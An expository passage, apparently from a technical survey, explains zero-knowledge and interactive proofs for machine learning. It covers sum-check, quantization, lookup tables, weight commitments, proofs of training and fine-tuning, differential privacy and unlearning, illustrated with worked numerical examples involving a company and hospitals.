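where *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on *z* (the direction in the space of weights in which that loss rises fastest), *g*ₜₑₛₜ is the same quantity for the test set, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. A positive score means that more weight on *z* would reduce the test error. Xu computed scores of this kind under multiparty computation and ranked 100 datasets almost as their true usefulness did, with a correlation of 92.3% when the datasets had unbalanced categories. The method was less reliable in part of that range. Among datasets in which cars outnumbered planes, the correlation fell to about 25%.

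Once payments depend on the score, deliberate manipulation is a bigger worry than honest error. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) produced the inflated scores mentioned earlier without changing the data. The score depends on both the example and the finished model, so whoever trains the model can look for weights that predict about as well as the honest ones but make chosen examples appear more important. If the company has a stake in one of the hospitals, it can use this method to shift payments to that hospital from the others.

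The hospitals could demand a proof that the company calculated the scores correctly. The company would commit to the model, the training data and the test set, and prove that the formula gives the published scores. This would stop it from inventing scores or calculating them on a different dataset, but not from using the attack by Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, because the scores are correct for the manipulated model. The hospitals would also need a proof that the agreed training algorithm produced that model, with its settings and random choices fixed in advance. They would have to agree on the test set too, because the company could otherwise favour a hospital by choosing test data that resembles its patients.

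## Turning a neural network into a statement that can be proved

The company has to express a neural network as a relation *R* that a proof system can handle, whether the hospitals want a proof of their scores, of the training or of a single diagnosis. A network is a stack of layers. Most of the computation is multiplying each layer's input, a table of numbers called activations, by a matrix of weights. Between these multiplications, the network applies other functions, such as square roots and exponentials. Computers do this in rounded arithmetic, but a proof system needs equations that hold exactly.

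### Exact fields and rounded numbers

Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, with larger results wrapping round. Division works too. Modulo 101, for example, 2 × 51 is 1, so multiplying by 51 is the same as dividing by 2. No result needs rounding, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. A verifier who compares them at one random point of a large field will therefore almost certainly detect any difference.

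Networks normally run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. Programmers usually cannot control this order on graphics processors (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025, *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*), so the same program can give different answers in two runs on the same machine.

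A field also has no rounding operation. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (Chen, Cheon and colleagues, 2019) observes that existing methods could verify 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642 but not that the product rounds to 2.46. Without rounding, each multiplication adds digits until the number no longer fits in the field.

### The integer model

Most proof systems for machine learning avoid floating point, as Allen and colleagues note, and accept some loss of fidelity in exchange for faster proofs. They replace the network with an integer model, in which whole numbers stand for multiples of a fixed scale. To store a group of numbers in *b* bits, a common rule sets the scale to

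*s* = (largest absolute value) / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),

then divides each number by *s* and rounds.

With eight bits, the weights 0.423, −1.27 and 0.048 have a scale of 0.01, and the inputs 2.54, 0.50 and −1.00 have a scale of 0.02. Dividing by these scales and rounding turns the weights into 42, −127 and 5, and the inputs into 127, 25 and −50. (The field stores −127 as *p* − 127.) Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 1,909, which represents 1,909 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.382. The answer without rounding is 0.391.

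If the next layer's inputs use a scale of 0.01, the model must divide 1,909 by 50 and round to 38. The prover supplies the quotient 38 and the remainder 9, shows that 1,909 = 50 × 38 + 9, and adds a range proof that the remainder lies between −25 and 24. Without the range proof, a quotient of 30 and a remainder of 409 would also pass.

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Ordinary software can choose new quantization scales for every input, but a proof system needs the scales fixed before the input arrives. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of proof-friendly quantization. The company runs sample inputs, records the largest activations, and sets the scales accordingly. Any larger values that appear later are reduced to the limit.

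The field must also be big enough that values don't wrap around. Systems based on elliptic curves use primes of about 256 bits, which leaves plenty of room. Many newer systems use primes of about 31 bits because computers handle them faster. A sum of products of 16-bit numbers can overflow these smaller fields, so the prover must split large values across several field elements, which adds work.

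### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Proofs are useful to a clinic only if checking an answer costs less than recomputing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test in the 1970s that achieves this for matrix products. Suppose the host claims that *AB* = *C*, where

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The clinic picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2). It computes *Br* = (17, 23) and then *A*(*Br*) = (63, 143). It also computes *Cr*, which is (63, 143) as well. If the host had changed the 50 to 51, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the clinic would notice.

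The clinic only multiplies matrices by vectors, so for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the ordinary method. If an entry of *C* is wrong and every number in *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry, only one value of that number makes the errors in the row cancel. In a field of *p* elements, a wrong *C* therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

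The host must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 2), it could change the bottom row to 45 and 49, which also gives 143. In floating point, the two results could differ in the last digits even if the host is honest, so the test would need a tolerance (see *Checking a sample, repeating the work, and penalties for cheating*). Freivalds' test also requires the clinic to have both matrices, and one of them contains the company's secret weights.

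### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one value from each matrix. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial. For the matrices above, these are

- *Ã*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*
- *B̃*(*y*, *z*) = 5 + 2*y* + *z*
- *C̃*(*x*, *z*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*z* + 4*xz*.

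When the variables are 0 or 1, the polynomials give the matrix entries: *Ã*(1, 0) is 3, the first entry in the second row of *A*. But they also have values at every other point of the field. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

*C̃*(*x*, *z*) = *Ã*(*x*, 0)*B̃*(0, *z*) + *Ã*(*x*, 1)*B̃*(1, *z*).

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random point, say *x* = 3 and *z* = 2. The claimed product gives *C̃*(3, 2) = 121.
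2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*y*) = *Ã*(3, *y*)*B̃*(*y*, 2) = 49 + 21*y* + 2*y*².
3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 49 + 72 = 121. It then picks a random *y*, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 204.
4. The verifier checks that *Ã*(3, 5) × *B̃*(5, 2) = 12 × 17 = 204.

If the host had changed 50 to 51, the claim in step 1 would be 127. The true *g* would fail step 3, so the host would have to send a false polynomial such as 52 + 21*y* + 2*y*². This passes step 3 but is caught in step 4 because it gives 207 at *y* = 5. The false and true polynomials can agree at two points at most.

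For larger matrices, *y* becomes a list of *v* binary digits, where 2ᵛ is the number of columns of *A*, and the protocol takes *v* rounds. In round *k* the prover sends

*g*ₖ(*X*) = Σ *Ã*(*x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁, *X*, *b*ₖ₊₁, …, *b*ᵥ) *B̃*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁, *X*, *b*ₖ₊₁, …, *b*ᵥ, *z*),

where the sum runs over every way of setting the remaining digits *b* to 0 or 1. The verifier checks that *g*ₖ has degree at most 2 and that *g*ₖ(0) + *g*ₖ(1) equals *g*ₖ₋₁(*r*ₖ₋₁), or the original claim in round one. It then picks *r*ₖ at random. After the last round it compares *g*ᵥ(*r*ᵥ) with the product of one value of *Ã* and one of *B̃*.

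A false claim about a sum passes the check with probability at most *vd*/|*F*|, where *d* is the degree in each variable and |*F*| is the size of the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a computer-checked proof of this bound. With 4,096 columns, *v* is 12 and *d* is 2, so this bound is 24/|*F*|, and the random choice of *x* and *z* adds another 24/|*F*|. In a 31-bit field the total is about one in 45 million. That is too high when a hash supplies the random values, because the prover can keep trying on its own computer until a false claim passes. Systems with small fields therefore draw these values from a larger field that contains the small one.

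The prover does little extra arithmetic. Once *x* and *z* are fixed, a single pass over each matrix reduces it to a list of 4,096 numbers, and each round halves the lists. This takes roughly 34 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the product itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) nevertheless finds that proving is orders of magnitude slower than running the network. One multiplication in a 256-bit field takes many machine operations, and until very recently provers did not use the fast matrix units of AI chips. The prover must also commit to a huge number of intermediate values. In systems that prove arbitrary programs, sum-check itself can become the bottleneck. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of field multiplications that sum-check needs.

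Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended the method to whole layered computations in 2008. Their protocol, GKR, starts from a claim about the output and uses sum-check to turn it into a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that many systems for neural networks build on sum-check or GKR because networks have this layered form. The prover's messages can reveal something about the weights, as the coefficients 49, 21 and 2 do in the example, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask those messages.

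### Lookup tables for the other functions

Some steps in a network aren't sums or products. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs exponentials. Normalisation, which keeps activations at a reasonable size, divides by a square root. Activation functions such as GELU are nonlinear. Writing these steps as field equations takes a lot of computation, so designers list every allowed input with its output in a public table, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears there.

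A popular method, LogUp, first merges each pair into one number with the help of a random multiplier. Suppose the network looks up the merged values 3, 3 and 5. The prover declares that it used entry 3 twice and entry 5 once, and the verifier checks

1/(*X* − 3) + 1/(*X* − 3) + 1/(*X* − 5) = 2/(*X* − 3) + 1/(*X* − 5)

at a random *X*. If the prover had used a value of 4 that isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(*X* − 4). Nothing on the right could match that term, and the two sides would differ at almost every *X*. The cost grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the table, which doubles with every extra bit of input.

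*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids lookups by changing the network. It replaces softmax with a polynomial and treats the normalisation factors as public inputs to the proof. This makes the relation smaller, but the proof shows only that the matrix computations are correct for the given factors. A host that supplied wrong factors would still pass unless someone checked them separately.

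### Tying the proof to the committed weights

At the end of GKR, the verifier needs the value of each weight polynomial at a random point but cannot see the weights. A polynomial commitment lets the host commit to all the weights once and later reveal each polynomial's value at any point, with a short proof that the value is correct.

A prover can show that it used the committed weights by hashing them again inside every proof and comparing the result with the published hash. This hashing is very slow, and was the main reason an early design of *FlashProve-Next* (2026) needed at least 10.94 billion units of proof data for a model with 0.6 billion weights, compared with 0.69 billion in a later design. Commit-and-prove systems such as *Artemis* (2024) avoid the hashing. In outline, the prover treats the weights inside the proof and the weights behind the commitment as two polynomials, and shows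 that they agree at a random point. Artemis works with several kinds of proof system and commitment, though the paper still describes this consistency check as one of the main sources of overhead in proving machine learning.

Polynomial commitments also require a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a powerful server to commit to 268 million numbers and prove one evaluation. When they measured fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the overhead of opening the fixed weights stayed almost constant as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so it accounts for the largest share of the total when inputs are short. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a language-model system that commits to the weights once, when the host registers the model, and reuses the commitment for every request.

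That system uses KZG commitments, which need public parameters built from a secret number. Anyone who knows the secret can open a commitment to a false value. The prototype generates its own parameters, which is enough for measuring speed, but a real service would need parameters from a ceremony in which many parties contribute randomness and at least one destroys its share.

If the weights are public and only the input is secret, the designers can write the weights into the relation as constants. *Bionetta* (2025) does this, which greatly reduces the work of proving the linear layers. However, each retrained model needs a new relation, and the method does not suit a company that wants to hide its weights.

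### The accuracy lost to proof-friendly numbers

Yoon and colleagues measured how much accuracy nine language models, the largest with 30 billion weights, lose when converted to integer arithmetic. They first simulated the arithmetic with ordinary software on graphics processors to test many settings without building a proof for each. They then ran real proofs for selected settings on DeepProve, an existing proof system for language models. Their main measure of accuracy was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

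Weights could be rounded more coarsely than activations. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, perplexity was at most about 1.2 times its original value. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models, and most needed 12- or 14-bit activations to recover.

Lookup tables degraded the models more. With 16-bit tables, small models such as GPT-2 worked almost as well as before, but several larger ones became useless. The failures came from the inverse square root in normalisation. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A 16-bit table has 65,536 entries, so neighbouring entries were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. A 24-bit table for this function alone, with entries 0.0039 apart, solved the problem.

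| Model | Perplexity, all tables 16-bit | Perplexity, 24-bit table for normalisation | Top-five overlap, 16-bit weights and activations | Top-five overlap, 12-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | × 1,497 | × 0.999 | 94% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | × 1,127 | × 1.000 | 96% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | × 32 | × 1.000 | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | × 131 | × 1.001 | 96% | 85% |

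The perplexity columns compare each model with a 16-bit version that computes the same functions exactly. The overlap columns show how many of the original model's five most likely next tokens are also among the integer model's five when it uses the better normalisation table. A fully integer model might do slightly worse, because the simulation left some operations, including the attention score calculation, in floating point.

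Lowering precision barely reduced proving time. Proving GPT-2 Small took 103 to 109 seconds at every setting from 8 to 16 bits, because the number of field operations barely changed. Shrinking two of its tables from 16 bits to 8 also made little difference, but enlarging them to 24 bits raised the time from 103 to 266 seconds. Yoon and colleagues could produce full proofs only for the GPT-2 models, so they could not measure how much proving time the 24-bit normalisation table would add in the larger models that need it.

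They also estimated how much longer the proof would take with floating point. For one token passing through the matrix products of a single block of Qwen2.5-14B, the integer proof took 95 seconds, while the floating-point proof would take about 34 hours, over 1,200 times as long. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days in floating point. They extrapolated the floating-point time from eight columns of each matrix and left out the other functions.

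Part of that gap may come from the proof systems rather than the number formats. The floating-point test proved each addition and multiplication with a general circuit, while DeepProve uses sum-check for whole matrix products. A smaller experiment used the same general-purpose prover for both kinds of arithmetic when calculating a score that suggests whether a model was trained on a given text. For 4,096 tokens, floating point needed 19 times as many processor steps and 2.8 times as much proving time. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with native support for standard double-precision floating-point numbers in every layer.

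### When the host serves a different model from the one it proves

Suppose the host serves the original floating-point model because graphics processors run it fastest, and uses the integer model only for proofs. A clinic sends a scan, and the served model gives a 50.3% probability that a growth is malignant, while the integer model gives 49.8%. If the clinic orders a biopsy above 50%, the two models lead to different decisions, and the host cannot prove the answer it gave even though it acted honestly.

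This is worse for language models, because each token influences the ones after it. If two models chose the same token 99% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would write the same 100-token answer only 37% of the time.

The host could serve the integer model to everyone. Answers and proofs would then match, but the auditor would have to certify the integer model, and the company would need fast software for running it. Yoon and colleagues note that existing proof systems lack such software for large language models. The host could instead run both models and treat the integer model's answer as the official one, but this would mean doing the work twice.

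The clinic could also accept a proof whenever the two answers are close, but a dishonest host could then substitute a model that needs less compute, as long as its answers stayed within the permitted difference. A commitment to the integer weights does not stop the host from changing the floating-point ones, so the clinic could not tell model substitution from rounding.

### Proofs for approximate answers

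Bitan and colleagues change the proof system instead of the model. In their version of sum-check, both sides compute with rounded numbers, and the verifier accepts when two values differ by no more than a tolerance δ. In the exact protocol, a false claim remains false after each round unless the prover is lucky, but in this version a prover can also cheat by shrinking its error slightly in each round until it falls within the tolerance.

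To rule this out, they bound how often a polynomial can be small, rather than how often it can be zero. They prove that a claim with an error above Δ passes with probability at most

*vd*/|*S*| + 2ᵛ((*v* + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/*c*),

where *S* is the set from which the verifier draws its random points, and *c* is about 2*d* for complex numbers and 3*d* for real ones. The bound is useful only when δ is far smaller than Δ, so the parties must calculate much more precisely than the accuracy they want to guarantee.

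In one example, a data owner has two long lists of numbers on the servers of two hospitals and wants to prove that the lists are almost uncorrelated without transferring either one. For lists of about a billion numbers, 111 extra bits of precision limit a cheater's chance of success to one half, and 227 extra bits limit it to one in a billion. Standard double-precision numbers have only 53 significant bits, but software can combine several machine words to get more. This is feasible, though slower than ordinary floating point.

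Those figures assume that a live verifier supplies the random points. When a hash supplies them instead, the prover can retry each round privately, and the bound becomes much weaker. For the same lists, Bitan and colleagues' formula for this case would require roughly 7,700 extra bits of precision to reach the usual 128-bit security. They conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would avoid the extra precision. They had no implementation, no matching commitment scheme for secret weights, and no extension to layered networks.

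*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic: Interactive Proofs for Wizards* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the extension to layers, an approximate version of GKR for any layered computation made of additions and multiplications. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact result, and almost always rejects an answer more than Δ away. Between these two thresholds, it may accept or reject. Because error is measured from the exact mathematical result, the parties don't have to agree on a rounding procedure.

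Errors must not shrink below the verifier's tolerance as the claim passes from layer to layer. Das and colleagues keep all random points on the unit circle of the complex plane, where they can bound how often a polynomial is small. They then work backwards from the input to choose a tolerance strict enough for every step. Given the results of all *S* operations in the network, the prover needs on the order of *S* log *S* further operations, which is close to the number needed to run the network.

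Precision is the main obstacle. For a computation of depth *L* with *S* operations, the theorem requires roughly *L* log *S* × log(*L* log *S*) extra bits per number, up to an unstated constant. If that constant were one, a computation with 1,000 layers and 8 billion operations would need about half a million bits per number. That precision is sufficient, and less may be enough in practice, but AI chips usually work with 16 bits or fewer. Softmax and normalisation would also need polynomial replacements. The zero-knowledge version sends data in proportion to the size of the secret input, so a proof about hidden weights would be at least as large as the model.

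Even with a fast version, the clinic and the host would still have to agree on Δ. Bitan and colleagues warn that a prover who controls the direction of each rounding error can push the result as far as the tolerance allows, and that limiting this in a deep network requires a separate analysis of how errors grow. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the host in the tumour example could report either 50.3% or 49.8%, and so decide whether the patient has a biopsy.

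## Proving how a model was trained

Hospitals that earn money according to influence scores need a proof of training, which shows that a committed model came from running a stated algorithm on committed data. *ZKBoost*, which covers models built from decision trees, writes this claim as a relation. The public part consists of a commitment com₁ to the model and a commitment com₂ to the dataset. The witness consists of the model *M*, the dataset *D*, and the random strings *r* and ρ behind the commitments. A neural network also needs a seed *s*, a short random number from which a generator derives every random choice in the training. The relation then holds when

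com₁ = Commit(*M*; *r*), com₂ = Commit(*D*; ρ) and *M* = Train(*D*; *s*).

Train is a public program that fixes the architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the arithmetic. Most systems use whole numbers instead of floating point.

### Choosing the random numbers

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches. Many training procedures also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations at each step so that the network doesn't rely on a few of them. If the relation didn't fix these random choices, the company could tamper with an update and attribute the difference to chance.

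A fixed seed doesn't help if the company picks it. Suppose one run in a hundred happens to give high influence scores to a hospital that the company partly owns. If the company tries 300 seeds, it has a 95% chance of finding such a run, and the proof for that run would be valid. Choosing the batch order gives the company even more control. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by choosing the order of ordinary training examples, without altering any of them.

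The company and an auditor can instead choose the seed together:

1. The company commits to its dataset, its recipe and a random string *a*.
2. The auditor publishes a random string *b*.
3. The company hashes *a* and *b* together to get the seed, and includes this calculation in the proof.

The company cannot control the result because it fixed *a* before seeing *b*, and the auditor cannot control it because *a* was still hidden when the auditor chose *b*. The auditor never learns the seed, which matters when the training adds secret noise to protect patients. But a company that dislikes its model could claim a hardware failure and ask for a new *b*, so the auditor should publish every request.

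### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a network estimates a tumour's width in millimetres from one measurement, *x* = 2. It has two layers with one weight each, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1. The true width is *y* = 10, the learning rate is 0.01, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Part of the step | Equation to prove | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | *h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*) | 6 |
| Forward pass | estimate = *w*₂*h* | 6 |
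| Backward pass | error *e* = estimate − *y* | −4 |
| Backward pass | gradient for *w*₂ = *eh* | −24 |
| Backward pass | gradient for *w*₁ = *ew*₂*x*, or 0 if *w*₁*x* is negative | −8 |
| Update | new *w*₂ = 1 − 0.01 × (−24) | 1.24 |
| Update | new *w*₁ = 3 − 0.01 × (−8) | 3.08 |

With the new weights the estimate is 7.64 mm, which is closer to 10. If a company skipped the backward pass and made up the gradients, they would not satisfy the gradient equations.

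In a real layer, the forward pass multiplies the input *A* by the weights *W*. The backward pass takes *G*, the gradient for the layer's output, and computes *A*ᵀ*G* for the weights and *GW*ᵀ for the layer below. Training therefore requires about three matrix products per layer, compared with one for inference, and the company can prove each by sum-check. It also has to prove the derivative of every nonlinear function.

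Two more checks connect the step to the rest of the run. The batch must come from the committed dataset, at the positions the seed determines. The starting weights must match the weights at the end of the previous step, or the company could assemble a false history from correct steps of unrelated runs.

### Folding many steps into one short proof

If each training step had a separate proof that took a tenth of a second to check, a clinic would need almost three hours to check 100,000 steps. Recursion reduces this to one check. Verifying a proof is a computation, so a prover can write it as equations and prove that it succeeded. The proof for step *t* then shows that one step of training leads from the previous weights to the current ones, and that the prover holds a valid proof for step *t* − 1. The clinic checks only the last proof because it covers the whole chain.

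Running a full verifier inside every proof takes a lot of computation. Folding postpones most of this work by merging two claims into one. For example, with a random multiplier of 7, the claims 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15 merge into 3 × (4 + 7 × 5) = 12 + 7 × 15, where both sides equal 117. If the company had claimed that 3 × 5 is 16, the right side would be 124. If either original claim is false, the merged claim is true for at most one multiplier, so the company can merge each new step into the running claim and prove the result once at the end. Training also multiplies secret values by each other, which produces extra terms that real folding schemes must keep track of.

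*MicroNova*, by Zhao, Setty and Cui, describes a general scheme of this kind for a function applied ℓ times in a row. Neither the size of the proof nor the time to check it depends on ℓ.

### The first systems, 2023 to 2024

Garg, Goel and colleagues introduced the formal definition in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). They proved the training of a logistic regression model, roughly a single-layer network, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The part of the proof that depended on the model took under ten minutes, after about an hour of work that depended only on the data. The whole proof was under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth the size of the dataset.

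Proofs for deep networks followed in the same year. zkDL could prove one training step of a 16-layer network with 200 million weights in under a minute, with each proof smaller than 20 kilobytes (IACR, 2023). A later version took less than a second per step for a network with 8 layers and 10 million weights, using batches of 64 examples. *zkDL* saved time by handling layers and steps in parallel (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023). Training has to run in order, but once it has finished, the company knows every intermediate value and can prove the layers and steps together.

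Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), added recursion, so that after every training step the prover has a proof of the whole run so far. In tests on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16, that proof was always 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check. The preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per step, 43 times faster than general-purpose recursion. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step from the published version.

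At 15 minutes a step, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and at 22 minutes it would take more than four. These estimates assume that one machine like the one in the test proves the steps one after another, that every step takes equally long, and that the model and batches are as small as in the test. With batches of 16, the run would cover 1.6 million images, or 32 passes through a collection of 50,000. More machines could shorten the wait by proving different steps at once and merging the results, but they would not reduce the total work. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving the same number of steps for a model with 10 billion weights would take about 2,900 years on one machine.

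Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, which builds audits on a proof of training. First, the model's owner commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the value of any function of the committed data and model, such as whether a particular photograph is in the dataset, and receive the answer with a proof. The team worked with image classifiers and simple recommender systems, and reported audit costs of $108 to $8,456.

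### Boosted trees

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables, and neural networks are often not the best choice for such data. XGBoost, a popular alternative, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree sorts records by questions such as "Is the tumour wider than 8 mm?" until they reach a leaf, whose weight adjusts the prediction.

Most of the work in training goes into finding the best questions. *ZKBoost* does not repeat this search, because the company already has the finished trees and only needs to prove that they are right. The prover runs every record through every tree to see which leaf it reaches. It then adds up two quantities at each leaf and combines these sums from the leaves to the root. Finally, it shows that each leaf has the correct weight and that no other permitted question would have scored higher. The prover can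 check different trees in parallel.

Suppose ten records reach a leaf, eight of them malignant, and the earlier trees gave each a 50% probability of malignancy. The gradient for a record is the predicted probability minus the label, so the gradients sum to 8 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.5 = −3. The second derivative for a record is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability, and these sum to 2.5. XGBoost limits large weights by adding a constant, usually 1, to the second sum, so the leaf's weight must be −(−3) / (2.5 + 1), or about 0.86. To prove this weight, the prover needs two sums and a division, however long the training took.

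For 100 trees of depth five, proving took 19 minutes with 569 patient records and 22 minutes with 30,001 credit records, so the number of records had little effect. The largest test took 53 minutes on a fast network and 93 minutes on a slower one, and required sending 154 gigabytes. The accuracy of the whole-number version of XGBoost was within one percentage point of the ordinary version's. However, the verifier must take part live, so each sceptical clinic would need its own session.

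*ZKBoost* also closes a loophole that affects other proofs about machine learning. To show that one question scores higher than another, the prover subtracts the scores and reads the sign from the leading binary digit of the difference. In seven binary digits, 5 is 0000101, and the leading 0 marks it as positive. But 5 is the same number as 106 modulo 101, and 106 is 1101010, which begins with a 1. A cheating company could use this second form to reverse the comparison and certify a badly built tree. *ZKBoost* works modulo a prime one less than a power of two, so that only zero has two forms, and adds a small check for zero.

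### Fine-tuning large language models

So far, proofs of training for language models have mostly covered low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small additions to them. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. LoRA can represent a change to it as the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, with 65,536 weights in total. The proof still has to cover the whole network, because training involves forward and backward passes through all of it.

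The first system for this task was *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA. On one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, proving one training step on a single text took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking each proof took between 1.9 and 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. They also calculate that a single step on a 7-billion-weight model needs 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one by one.

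VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each training step. At its rates for the largest model, 1,000 steps would take 69 hours to prove and about an hour to check. A newer system, VFT, folds the steps into one certificate that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. According to Xia and colleagues, VFT needs 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large processors. They found no report of the model's size, so the two systems are hard to compare.

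### Reward scores from another company

Developers often train a chatbot further with a reward model, which scores its answers so that training can favour the better ones. If another company runs the reward model, the scores enter the training as data. That company could save money by using a smaller model, and the developer's proof of training would still be valid.

In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) attach to each score a proof tied to a specific request, a committed reward model and its numerical settings. These ties matter because, in their tests, a standard proof of inference stayed valid after they swapped such details, for example by attaching it to another request. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Even at the fastest rate, 100,000 scores would take one machine 58 days. They recommend the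 system for delayed audits and payments.

The proof begins after the software has turned the text into numbers, so the conversion still requires trust. The provable model ranked between 93.5% and 99% of answer pairs the same way as the original. The system also does not test whether the reward model is well trained or unbiased.

### Pre-training the largest models

A proof of fine-tuning does not cover pre-training, the earlier stage that produces the original weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that proving pre-training with existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training itself.

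An alternative is to prove only selected training steps. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and recipe, then records hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices the auditor controls hash the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot invent a training run. The auditor later picks some steps, and the developer proves that randomly chosen parts of those steps were computed correctly in the original floating-point arithmetic.

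The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues requires graphics processors to give identical results every time. In tests, this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%. The researchers estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10% for the developer, not counting the proofs. They hope to have a working prototype in about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token, though frontier developers increasingly rely on both.

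### Proving that training protected individual records

Some buyers care less about the whole run than about one property of it. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single record. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models, it requires

P(Train(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(Train(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. To provide this protection, the company training the model shrinks any record's gradient that is longer than a set limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The company then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out, and a hospital cannot tell from the weights whether the company added it.

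Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), proves that the company applied the limit and added the right noise. The company and the auditor choose the randomness together, because a company that controlled it could pick harmless values. The system certified a model with 91% accuracy on small photographs at ε = 0.55 and δ = 0.00001, but the proof took about 100 hours. VeriDP, a more recent system that Xia and colleagues tested, handles networks with up to 11.2 million weights. It needs 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, and its main constraint is memory.

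The certificate applies to one model and one record. If the company releases ten models trained on the same scans, each with ε = 0.55, the standard addition rule guarantees only ε = 5.5. The factor *e*^ε then rises from 1.7 to about 245. A patient with twenty scans in the archive also has much weaker protection than a patient with one. The guarantee does not restrict the company, which has the scans.

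### Proving that a model no longer uses a record

A patient may ask the company to remove a scan and its influence on the model. Examining the new weights cannot establish whether the company has done so, because training with and without a given record can lead to practically the same weights (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*). The company therefore has to prove how it produced the new weights.

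*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company can prove that it has honoured a request to remove a scan. The company first proves that it trained the old model on the old dataset. After the request, it proves that it ran an agreed removal procedure and that the new dataset does not contain the scan. One way to prove absence is to sort the hashes of all the scans before building the Merkle tree. If the scan's hash begins with 52, and the adjacent positions 41 and 42 in the sorted list hold hashes that begin with 3f and 7a, the scan cannot be in the tree.

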